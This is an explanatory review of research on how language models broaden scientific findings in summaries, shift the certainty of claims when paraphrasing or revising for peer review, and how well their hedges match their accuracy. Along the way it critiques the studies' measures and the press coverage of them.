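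Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models mostly did worse than older ones. The number of generalized summaries rose from 51 to 89 between LLaMA versions, and from 19 to 31 and then 40 across Claude versions. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, producing fewer than GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the change may come from how the researchers accessed the models. They ran the older models in the table through a programming interface, where they could fix the settings, but used the public chat websites for all the newer ones except LLaMA 3.3. Companies don't disclose all the settings and instructions their websites add. The LLaMA comparison doesn't have this problem, and it shows the largest rise.

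### Against summaries by experts

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short summaries of medical research written by experts for other doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained a generalized conclusion, but summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

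An odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, so it does not mean that the models generalized nearly five times as often. If 20 of 100 expert summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, which corresponds to 55 summaries in 100, less than three times as many. The figure is also pooled across models that differed widely. The odds ratios against the experts, converted from the regression coefficients, were about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. ChatGPT-4, the website version of GPT-4 Turbo, summarized the articles three times, with odds ratios of about 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5.

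People broaden findings too, as news coverage of the study shows. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts used 600 of the models' summaries, none of them from a Llama model. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* said that in up to 73% of cases the models "produce inaccurate conclusions". But the 73% figure comes from one model given one instruction, and the coders did not judge whether the conclusions were accurate.

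The comparison has two limitations. A text counts as generalized if it contains even one generalized statement, so a longer summary has more chances to count, and the regressions do not adjust for length. The expert summaries were also an unusually strict standard. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers, who have reasons to hype results, might generalize more than *Journal Watch* authors do, and the record of British university press releases makes that likely. A doctor who replaces *Journal Watch* with ChatGPT-4o probably gets broader claims, but the study does not show whether someone who replaces press releases with it would too.

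### Was the broader wording really broader?

Of the 200 abstracts, 108 (54%) already contained a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical, so the other 88 must have been among the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals. That left models very little to broaden in this group. When simply asked to summarize these 100 abstracts, each of the four older models produced between 5 fewer and 3 more generalized conclusions than the abstracts contained, and the newer models did not summarize them. Nearly all the evidence of broadening therefore comes from medicine.

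Medical papers may differ because of their journals' house style. Peters and Chin-Yee note that top medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results. A model that reports every finding in the present tense will therefore appear to broaden papers from *The Lancet* but not papers from *Nature*, even if it treats both the same way.

Tense seems to have decided most of the classifications. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the shifts by type for the older models. For each of these models and each instruction, the number of specific overgeneralizations equals the number of shifts from past to present tense. For GPT-4 Turbo after a simple request, both are 41. A generic is in the present tense by definition, so coders who looked only at tense would apparently have reached the same totals.

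How much an overgeneralization matters depends on what else changed in the summary. The following two summaries each count as one overgeneralization. One abstract said that among adults with obesity, bariatric (weight-loss) surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the patients, the outcome and the cautious verb, so it is hard to see how anyone could be misled. By contrast, LLaMA 3.3 called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. The authors had concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was superior to placebo over 26 weeks, without an effect on body mass index. The summary omitted the dose, the comparison and the duration, and added that the drug is safe.

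The measure also misses some real broadening. The conclusion of the invented migraine trial is in the present tense ("the tablet may reduce"), so the coders would already have classed it as generalized. A model could then widen it from women aged 40 to 60 to all adults without adding to either count. The measure can also miss shifts from association to cause. An abstract on women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy said that each additional favourable factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, although the new causal claim is the more serious fault.

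Another objection is that some of the broader conclusions may be true and well supported. If ten earlier trials had found the same effect of enoxaparin, a generic claim about that effect would fairly describe what doctors know. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that science needs generalizations and that the public wants to know what results mean for them now. They reply that they compared summaries with their sources and did not assess what the evidence warranted. They think a user who asks only for a summary should get claims as broad as those in the original, whose authors may have avoided a wider claim because they lacked the evidence for it. Peters told Live Science that broader wording can look harmless, or even useful, to readers who don't notice that the meaning has changed.

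This reply works well for dulaglutide, because a doctor who reads only the summary cannot recover the missing dose and duration. It works less well as a general rule. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, points out that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for. Every summary leaves out some limits, and one written for a patient should leave out more than one written for a specialist. The coders did not ask the important question, which is whether the missing limit would have changed what the reader believed or did.

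It is also unclear how much tense affects how broadly readers interpret a conclusion. In their 2026 survey on generics, Peters and colleagues found that people and chatbots together rated past-tense conclusions as narrower than generics, which supports the coding. But the effect was much larger for experts. The published averages imply that psychologists lowered their ratings by roughly three quarters of a point out of five, and laypeople by only about a quarter. Peters and colleagues conclude that the past tense may not reliably stop laypeople from overgeneralizing. If so, a summary that keeps the past tense may protect them less than the 2025 counts suggest.

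Most survey respondents thought that a significant finding should be reported with "This study suggests that" followed by a generic. Under the 2025 criteria, a summary that used this wording for a past-tense abstract would count as an overgeneralization. LLaMA 3.3's sentence about enoxaparin began with "the study suggests that" and was counted as one. Peters and Chin-Yee consider hedged claims problematic too, because the original researchers may have lacked the evidence for a broader claim. Many readers would nevertheless regard such a sentence as careful reporting.

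### Why might models do this?

Peters and colleagues designed the survey partly to narrow down why models use generics so often in summaries. They ran it 50 times each on ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both models rated generics as broader and more credible than laypeople did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher for breadth and 1.05 points higher for credibility, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 and 0.69 points higher. Both models also gave higher ratings for impact, meaning how likely one would be to read more about a finding, share it or use it.

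Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics in summaries because they overrate the credibility of generics. Another possible explanation is that models treat changing "reduced" to "reduces" as a change of style, because their training has not linked the past tense to a narrower claim. The ratings fit this explanation. By the same rough calculation as for people, the two models hardly changed their ratings of breadth when a conclusion moved from the generic to the past tense.

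The same survey contains evidence against the credibility explanation. Asked how best to report a significant finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its runs, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. In one run it explained that hedging could "dilute the message" for non-experts. But DeepSeek chose the bare generic in only 2 of its 50 runs and the past tense in 20, even though it had rated generics as more widely applicable than ChatGPT-5 had. High ratings and a preference for generics therefore do not always go together. The researchers also did not ask either model to summarize anything, so the link between ratings and summaries remains a guess, and they acknowledge that their results are correlational.

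The high ratings may sometimes be justified. DeepSeek often cited related findings or a scientific consensus to support its ratings, and a model is trained on far more of the literature than any survey respondent has read. Peters and colleagues reply that even a well-replicated generic hides variation between people, and that many studies that found no effect are missing from the published literature. But if some ratings reflect knowledge of other studies, those ratings show little about how the model interprets a generic on its own.

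Peters and Chin-Yee had already offered other explanations in 2025. Models learn from papers whose authors often overgeneralize, so they may learn to do the same. Human raters may also prefer confident, widely applicable answers during fine-tuning, which would reward models for leaving out limits. In support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, released only as a research preview, generalized less than most of the other new models. But that is one model, and previews have usually been fine-tuned too. Rater preference is a plausible cause, but it doesn't by itself explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 medical abstracts and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71.

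### Does it matter if a model has read only the abstract?

Many articles are behind paywalls, so a model may know a study only from its abstract. If authors state their findings more strongly there than in the rest of the article, a model could repeat the abstract faithfully and still claim too much. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) looked for this difference in eight journals from the publisher MDPI, in fields from agronomy to the humanities. Thelwall gave the full text of each article to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model named the main result and then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. About 14,000 articles received all three scores.

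In six of the journals, the discussion had the lowest average score. The abstract scored highest in some of these, including the healthcare and chemistry journals, and the conclusions scored highest in others. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. Authors may put most of their caveats in the discussion, which would explain its low scores in the six journals. A model given only the abstract does not have that section.

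Thelwall infers that models relying on abstracts may express findings with too much certainty. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because GPT-OSS was always given the whole article and never had to summarize a study or answer a user's question about one. It also produced all three scores in one reply, so its scores for the sections may have influenced each other. Thelwall did not compare them with human ratings, arguing that how a model interprets the text is what matters here. That is a fair reason, but the scores then show only how one model interprets abstracts, and people might not find the same abstracts overstated. A direct test would give a model a paper's abstract in one session and the full text in another, and compare what it tells the user.

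Giving models the full text would probably not stop them from broadening findings. When Peters and Chin-Yee had ChatGPT-4o summarize whole articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about 24 times as high in its summaries as in the articles. When it summarized abstracts, they were 9 times as high. For DeepSeek, the figures were about 41 for articles and 3 for abstracts. The two tests used different texts and instructions, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the models used the extra caveats in the full text to keep their conclusions narrow.

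### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Searches of preprints, PubMed and the wider web in October 2026 found no replication with models released that year. ChatGPT-5's preference for bare generics suggests that the tendency to broaden findings outlasted the 2025 study, but choosing between four wordings of a finding is much simpler than summarizing an article. The closest evidence on 2026 models also comes from a task other than summarizing. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT versions often narrowed authors' claims when asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review.

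It would therefore be a mistake to quote 73%, or any other figure from the table, as the rate at which current chatbots overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee intended their method to be reused with later models, and repeating it unchanged would show whether the counts have fallen. To find out whether the summaries have become less misleading, the coders would also need to record which patients, doses, comparisons and durations each summary left out, and ask specialists which omissions mattered.

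## Do models make claims sound more certain, or less, when they rewrite them?

Models do both, and the direction depends heavily on the request. When researchers asked models to paraphrase a finding or turn it into news, most raised its certainty more often than they lowered it. Recent GPT models added doubts and withdrew some of the original claims when asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review.

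Dropping "may" from the migraine conclusion makes it sound more certain without widening its scope. If the rewrite was meant to keep the meaning, this is a certainty distortion, even if the original expressed too much or too little certainty.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, assume that every text x has an expressed certainty c(x) between 0 and 1. The certainty difference between an original and its rewrite is

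δ = c(rewrite) − c(original).

If "the tablet may reduce migraine days" had a certainty of 0.5 and "the tablet reduces migraine days" had 0.9, δ would be 0.4. The rate of certainty distortion in a set of texts is the share in which anything changed:

CD = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) / (number of pairs).

This rate splits into increases (δ > 0) and decreases (δ < 0). It records how often certainty changes but not by how much.

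Nobody can measure c(x) directly, and older certainty classifiers, which score one text at a time, miss small changes. Belem and colleagues therefore had a model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, estimate the difference in certainty between the two texts. They labelled the texts "Text A" and "Text B", without saying which was the original, and asked the judge to reason about which presented the main finding more confidently. It answered on a five-point scale from "clearly A" through "no clear difference" to "clearly B". Models often favour a text because of its position, so they asked again with the order reversed. If both answers favoured the same text but by different amounts, they kept the weaker answer. If the answers contradicted each other, they recorded a tie.

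To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 American adults with at least an undergraduate degree each compare 20 pairs from a pool of 240. The adults agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 out of a possible 1. The mean correlation between one person's answers and the average answer of the others was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for the judge. The judge therefore predicts the average reader better than a typical reader does, but this is a modest achievement when readers agree so little. Many readers would presumably not notice a change that the judge reports. The annotators also compared only scientific findings, so the check did not cover the radiology sentences that made up half of the experiment.

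The judge sometimes finds a difference in certainty where there should be none. In a preliminary trial, the researchers gave it 100 pairs designed to be equally certain. It called 62 of them ties, gave inconsistent answers on 25, and found an increase in 9 and a decrease in 4. Three of the researchers also often disagreed about which of these pairs were equal. With pairs designed to differ, the judge identified 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. It therefore seldom misses an obvious change, but low distortion rates may consist partly of false alarms.

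### Paraphrases and news

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them selected because they expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The first four columns of figures give the share of rewrites that changed the level of certainty, and the last two give the number of increases in certainty for each decrease.

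| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, findings | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
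| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Belem and colleagues report distortion in up to 75% of outputs, with most models 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise certainty than to lower it. That is accurate, but for scientific findings "most" means three of the five models. The other two, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, raised and lowered certainty about equally often, and in radiology Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

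In one radiology example, the report listed chronic lung disease as one of several possible explanations for the extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the disease too early. In news writing, Claude Haiku and Gemini often began with phrases such as "Scientists have" and used verbs such as "discovered", whereas GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept "We find" and the authors' verbs.

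The great majority of the changes counted in the 75% figure are slight. When the researchers counted only the pairs that the judge called clearly different, the rate for news fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still made 1.4 to 1.8 times as many clear increases in certainty as clear decreases. The judge also appears to make mistakes. A radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model changed this to say that it was difficult to determine whether there was fluid. The judge called the model's version clearly more certain, although both versions leave the question open.

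Even a careless writer with no bias would tend to make very tentative sentences more certain and very firm ones less certain, because there is little room to change them in the other direction. Belem and colleagues therefore compared how models rewrote the most and least certain findings. All the models except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the most tentative findings but lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the firmest. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already firm.

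Shortening explains part of the inflation, since "may" and "the evidence suggests" are easy to cut. But several models also raised certainty in about 45–55% of the news sentences whose length was within one word of the original's. Journalistic habit probably explains another part. The judge found a change in 23.9% of cases when it compared the same findings with news sentences that people had written about them. The journalists had not received the models' instructions, so this comparison doesn't show that people would do better at the same task.

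The pattern was similar for whole documents. When the models rewrote or summarised 500 abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims that the judge could match with the original, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In X-ray reports, they changed only 2–5%. These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences, because the judge first had to find the matching claims and nobody has checked its judgements of documents against human ones.

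### Larger models

Belem and colleagues also tried larger models from three of the families on the news task. Subtracting increases from the total gives the decreases:

| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
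| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The larger Claude models inflated certainty less than the small one, though Opus 4.7 still raised it more often than it lowered it. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so not all the models in this experiment inflated certainty. The judge belongs to the GPT-5.4 family, which might have affected the result, but an older classifier unrelated to GPT also found more decreases than increases in GPT-5.4-mini's news sentences.

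GPT-5.4 is not cautious about everything, however. When it paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised certainty in 16.2% and lowered it in 2.8%.

### Repeated paraphrasing

A text may pass through a model more than once, for example when one person uses a model to paraphrase a report and another uses one to paraphrase the result. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and they compared each version with the original text.

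For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round of rewriting, but for radiology, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of about 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and about 40% after five. Across the models, the share grew by 13 to 20 percentage points, while decreases in certainty hardly grew. In one chain of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each step looks like a small error at most, but the last version states as fact what the radiologist had only considered possible.

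The radiology sentences contained about three times as many uncertainty markers per 100 words as the scientific findings did, so rewriting could remove more of them. The difference arose partly because the researchers deliberately chose many uncertain radiology sentences. The overall rate of inflation would probably be lower in ordinary reports, which consist mostly of firm statements such as "the right lung is clear", but losing a "could" does the most damage in the uncertain sentences.

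### Revising for peer review

Liao and colleagues studied what happens when an author asks a model for help with a submission. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that no chatbot had influenced the writing. They then had twelve models, eight of them GPT versions, revise each paragraph "so that it holds up under peer review". They gave the models only the paragraph and a phrase identifying its place in the paper.

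DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not know who had written each text, labelled every sentence. It counted an ungrounded qualification if a sentence did any of the following without support in the original paragraph:

- said what the results do not show ("these gains do not by themselves establish that…");
- raised a new doubt or called for a missing check;
- limited a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

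The main measure is the number of such sentences per 100 words. DeepSeek also listed the claims in each original and recorded what each revision did to them. A claim counted as softened if the revision made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision said the original version did not hold or had not been shown.

The sentence labels are fairly reliable. DeepSeek recognised 97% of the ungrounded qualifications that the researchers planted as a test, and wrongly flagged 6% of planted claims and genuine limitations. The retraction counts are less reliable, because other models that repeated the tracking often disagreed about which claims a revision had retracted. But they agreed that GPT-6-astra retracted the most.

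The authors' own paragraphs contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. Revisions by GPT-4o contained 0.02, by GPT-5.5 0.29 and by GPT-6-astra 0.94, which is roughly one per paragraph. GPT-6-astra also softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 added 0.05 per 100 words, softened 12% of the claims and retracted 0.4%. GPT-6-astra ran with high reasoning effort in this test, however, while Claude ran without its extended thinking mode. In a later experiment Claude had that mode switched on, and the difference remained:

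| Request | GPT-6-astra: softened | GPT-6-astra: retracted | Claude Opus 5.5: softened | Claude Opus 5.5: retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Maximize the chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Address concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% | 15% | 1.1% |
| Address a review that the model has just written | 27% | 25.3% | 20% | 1.2% |

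In the last row, each model listed the paragraph's weaknesses before revising it. One paragraph originally said that a network "has better stability properties", and a revision changed this to "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". GPT-5.5 had hardly ever retracted a claim before, but here it retracted 10.8% of them. Claude added many more qualifications than before but still retracted very little. Since each model wrote its own review, some of the gap between the models may come from how harsh the reviews were.

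### Why polishing and checking have opposite effects

None of the 12 models added ungrounded qualifications when asked only to polish the paragraph. GPT-6-astra's rate was 0.03 per 100 words, no higher than the authors' own. Telling the models that the paragraph would go to a leading conference made no difference as long as they only had to polish it.

Liao and colleagues first suspected that the mention of reviewers was responsible, so they asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph without mentioning review. GPT-6-astra then added 0.61 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.77 when the same template asked for a paragraph that would hold up under review, and it retracted claims about as often. When asked to state each claim "as strongly as the evidence warrants", it added 0.39. The mention of reviewers is therefore only part of the explanation. A model can polish a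 paragraph without changing its claims, but to make the paragraph accurate or protect it against criticism, the model has to decide whether each claim is justified. Naming a reviewer's likely concerns also prompts it to look for objections.

The models also had to make that decision from a single paragraph, and almost any claim looks poorly supported if the experiments behind it are on another page. To test whether this caused the doubts, Liao and colleagues gave each model a sheet with a paper's method and every reported result, including the unfavourable ones, and asked it to write the paragraphs itself. GPT-6-astra still put at least one ungrounded qualification into every discussion paragraph, so missing results can't be the whole explanation.

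### Was the caution justified?

A doubt that has no support in one paragraph may be supported elsewhere in the paper, so two PhD students read the full papers to judge GPT-6-astra's revisions. They examined 58 claims from the condition where the model was asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. DeepSeek had marked 46 of these claims as retracted.

The students agreed that the revision had changed 48 of the claims. They both judged 28 of these changes warranted and 10 unnecessary, and disagreed or gave another verdict on the rest. Of the 18 changes that both called retractions, they both judged 13 warranted and one unnecessary. Eight of the retracted claims were ones that the paper's results contradicted or supported only in a weaker form, and another eight were untested explanations of a result. None was a claim that both students considered well supported.

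In one of these, the authors had attributed a pattern in their results to some datasets being simpler. GPT-6-astra replied that the comparisons did not separate text length from the datasets' other characteristics. The students agreed, because nothing in the paper separated them. A model can detect this kind of fault without seeing the whole paper, since authors often explain a result in a sentence or two without mentioning any test of the explanation.

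The students judged 60 of the qualifications that GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added. They agreed that 36 were redundant (not wrong, but telling a careful reader nothing new), 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Often the authors had already hedged or limited the claim. A retraction responds to a specific claim that may well be overstated, whereas a remark that results hold "in the evaluated settings" is true of every experiment, so it seldom tells the reader anything about this one.

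GPT-6-astra also made some good claims worse. One paper had found that lay summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify research more than others do, and its readability scores supported this. GPT-6-astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The revision replaced the finding with a doubt that the paper had already resolved by measuring the simplification.

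In this small check, the students counted fewer retractions than the automatic tracking did. They agreed with DeepSeek on at most 18 of the 46 claims it had marked as retracted. The retraction rates in the table may therefore be too high, but the difference between the two models is large enough that it is probably real.

### AI reviewers and human readers

Liao and colleagues then compared GPT-6-astra's polished paragraphs with those it had revised to address a reviewer's concerns. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the revised paragraphs 1.84 points higher for soundness and 1.22 higher overall on a ten-point scale, and also rated them clearer. Claude Opus 5.5's revisions gained less, 0.67 points for soundness and 0.69 overall.

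The revisions differed from the polished versions in many ways, so the researchers had another model delete only the ungrounded qualifications from revisions by four models. The overall score fell by 0.82 points on average and the soundness score by 1.12. The shorter text may explain some of the drop, because the score fell most where the most words were deleted. But even when less than 15% of the words were deleted, the overall score fell by 0.41. AI reviewers apparently give higher scores for the qualifications themselves, although most of the ones the students checked were redundant.

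Four PhD students who did not know the purpose of the study read 20 of GPT-6-astra's paragraphs, seeing either the polished or the revised version of each. On seven-point scales, they rated the revised versions 0.70 points lower for ease of reading and 1.05 points higher for the effort needed to understand them. They rated the authors' apparent certainty at 4.35 out of five in the polished versions and 3.38 in the revised ones. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra qualifications made the text more tiring to read but did not stop these expert readers from understanding it.

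Liao and colleagues asked the human readers and the AI reviewers partly different questions. They asked the AI reviewers whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, which encourages them to favor narrower claims, but did not ask the human readers about soundness. The answers about clarity are more comparable, and the two groups disagreed on it. Four readers are too few to represent scientists in general. But if the disagreement holds up, an author who revises a paper until an AI reviewer approves it will make it worse for human readers.

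### Counting hedges in published abstracts

If models change how certain claims sound in experiments, they might also have this effect on published papers. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 and split them into those from before and after ChatGPT's release. They counted ten hedges, such as "may", "could" and "suggest", in the abstracts. The rate fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. For an average abstract of 177 words, that is about one hedge in every three abstracts before the release and one in every four after. The rate of seven assertive verbs, including "demonstrate", "outperform" and "establish", stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000 words.

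Jang and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with models removing caution. They argue that if the field's norms had changed instead, assertive words should have become more common as hedges declined. That does not follow, because researchers can stop writing "may" without starting to write "demonstrate". The fall in hedging may also be too large for models alone to explain. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to their whole later period and the other abstracts had not changed, the modified ones would have had to lose nearly every hedge to produce the fall. Researchers may have used models more at these conferences or later in the period, but topics and writing habits may also have changed.

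A comparison of two periods also cannot show whether hedging was already declining. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, dealt with this by studying trends. They fitted monthly averages from 638,937 preprints to the equation

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T,

where t is the month, I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and T is the number of months since. The old trend is β₁, a sudden jump is β₂, and β₃ is the change in the trend. For hedging in abstracts, they reported the yearly change in trend in units of the earlier variation. It was −1.31 for artificial intelligence, −0.98 for statistics, −0.56 for quantitative biology and +0.81 for medRxiv, which hosts medical preprints.

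The last figure shows that the trend in medicine became more positive, which doesn't necessarily mean that hedging rose. If hedges had been falling by 0.3 per 1,000 words each year and then fell by 0.1 a year, the change in trend would be positive even though the abstracts contained fewer hedges every year. The medRxiv records also start only in June 2019, so most of the earlier trend comes from the pandemic, when medical preprints may have been unusual. The figures do show that hedging did not change in the same direction everywhere, so the decline in machine learning isn't evidence about science as a whole.

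Neither count shows whether a person or a model wrote the text, since either can delete or keep a hedge such as "may". Hubarava and Ineichen avoid attributing individual changes to models. They point out that "delve", once a well-known sign of ChatGPT, became common and then declined, perhaps because authors learned to avoid it.

A count also can't show whether a hedge was needed. If five large trials confirmed the effect of the migraine tablet, removing "may" from the next abstract would be a correction. Some words on the list aren't always hedges, such as "could" in "problems that earlier methods could not solve". A word count can also make extremely cautious writing look confident. The kind of qualification GPT-6-astra uses most, "these comparisons do not establish", contains none of Jang and colleagues' ten hedges but does contain "establish", which they count as assertive.

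### Fitting the results together

The experiments conflict less than they appear to, partly because they measure different things. Belem and colleagues counted changes in both directions. Liao and colleagues looked mainly for weakening, and although their tracker could label a claim as strengthened, they did not report how often it did so. Their finding that polishing adds no defensive qualifications doesn't show that polishing preserves certainty, because a model could remove a "may" from every paragraph and still score zero on ungrounded qualifications.

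The starting text also affects the result. Many of the radiology sentences were tentative, so a model that altered them could more easily make them firmer. Computer science authors hedge little and often explain results they have not tested, so a critical model has a lot to tone down. Neither team tested both hedged and unhedged claims with both kinds of request, which a fair comparison would require.

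Models differ even when given the same text and request. GPT-5.4, the only model in both studies, lowered the certainty of news sentences twice as often as it raised it. It also softened 20% of the claims in the paragraphs it revised for review, so it did not soften claims only because the request mentioned reviewers. Claude Opus 4.7 still tended to raise the certainty of news sentences, and Claude Opus 5.5 softened comparatively few claims when revising for review. The two Claude results come from different versions, so they show at most that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may change certainty in different directions.

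Nobody has established why models change how certain claims sound. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they already believe and found no meaningful correlation. They suggest that models may instead have learned the habits of each genre, or that fine-tuning may have rewarded decisive answers, as earlier research on question answering indicates. Fine-tuning could equally have taught later GPT versions to anticipate criticism, but Liao and colleagues could not test this because they observed only the models' output.

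The person harmed is also more likely to notice an added hedge than a missing one. An author who asks for a revision has the original paragraph and knows the experiments, so she can delete a needless hedge. A patient who reads a simplified X-ray report usually can't tell that the radiologist wrote "could".

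## Do a model's hedges match its chance of being right?

In tests so far, models' hedges match their chance of being right only loosely. On hard factual questions, most models word wrong answers about as firmly as right ones unless the user asks them to hedge. Even when asked, they can use the same hedge at quite different levels of confidence across sets of questions. A judge can compare the hedges in a model's rewrite with those in the original text, but an answer from the model's weights has no original, so researchers compare its hedges with the truth or with signs of the model's own confidence.

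### Two meanings of "probably"

A model needs to hedge when the published evidence is uncertain, and also when it may have the answer wrong. Suppose a user asks whether the migraine tablet works in men. Nobody has tested it in men, so a good answer is that the evidence is very uncertain, and a model with the paper in its input can be almost sure that this answer is right. Suppose the user then asks how many chromosomes a rare fern has. Botanists have counted them and nobody disputes the number, but the model may have seen it only once in training and may give a different number each time.

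The GRADE and IPCC vocabularies express uncertainty in the evidence, but not the chance that a model has recalled a fact incorrectly. If a model is unsure of its recall and writes that a fern "probably" has 240 chromosomes, a reader may conclude that botanists disagree. Writing "I may have the count wrong" would prevent the misunderstanding.

Most experiments test whether a model's hedges match its chance of being right, because they score answers against a key. If the key lists the tablet as effective, a model that answers "it may work" will look underconfident, even if "may" correctly conveys a low grade of evidence. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model describes the state of research well.

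*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) is closer to the first meaning. It gave nine models, most of them small, 100 sampled probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system for events such as cancer or a severe drug reaction. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The models generally made the same choice when given the same numbers again, but their phrases did not reliably match the numbers. They did much worse on certainty than on likelihood, and giving them the summary statistics did not solve the problem.

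The task may explain part of the poor result on certainty. The widest simulated forecast had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might call all the forecasts "highly certain" or "somewhat certain", but the scoring penalised models for leaving phrases unused.

### Expected calibration error

To measure verbal calibration, researchers first assign a probability to each hedge. They group a model's claims by that probability, work out what share of each group is true, and average the gaps between the two figures, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

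ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of claims, |Bₘ| is the number in group m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are true, and conf(Bₘ) is their average stated probability. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about headaches, using three hedges:

| Hedge | Stated probability | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly" | 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
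| "Probably" | 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "Possibly" | 0.40 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.125, so the stated probabilities are off by 12.5 percentage points on average. This average does not show the direction of the gaps. The model is overconfident when it writes "almost certainly" and underconfident when it writes "possibly".

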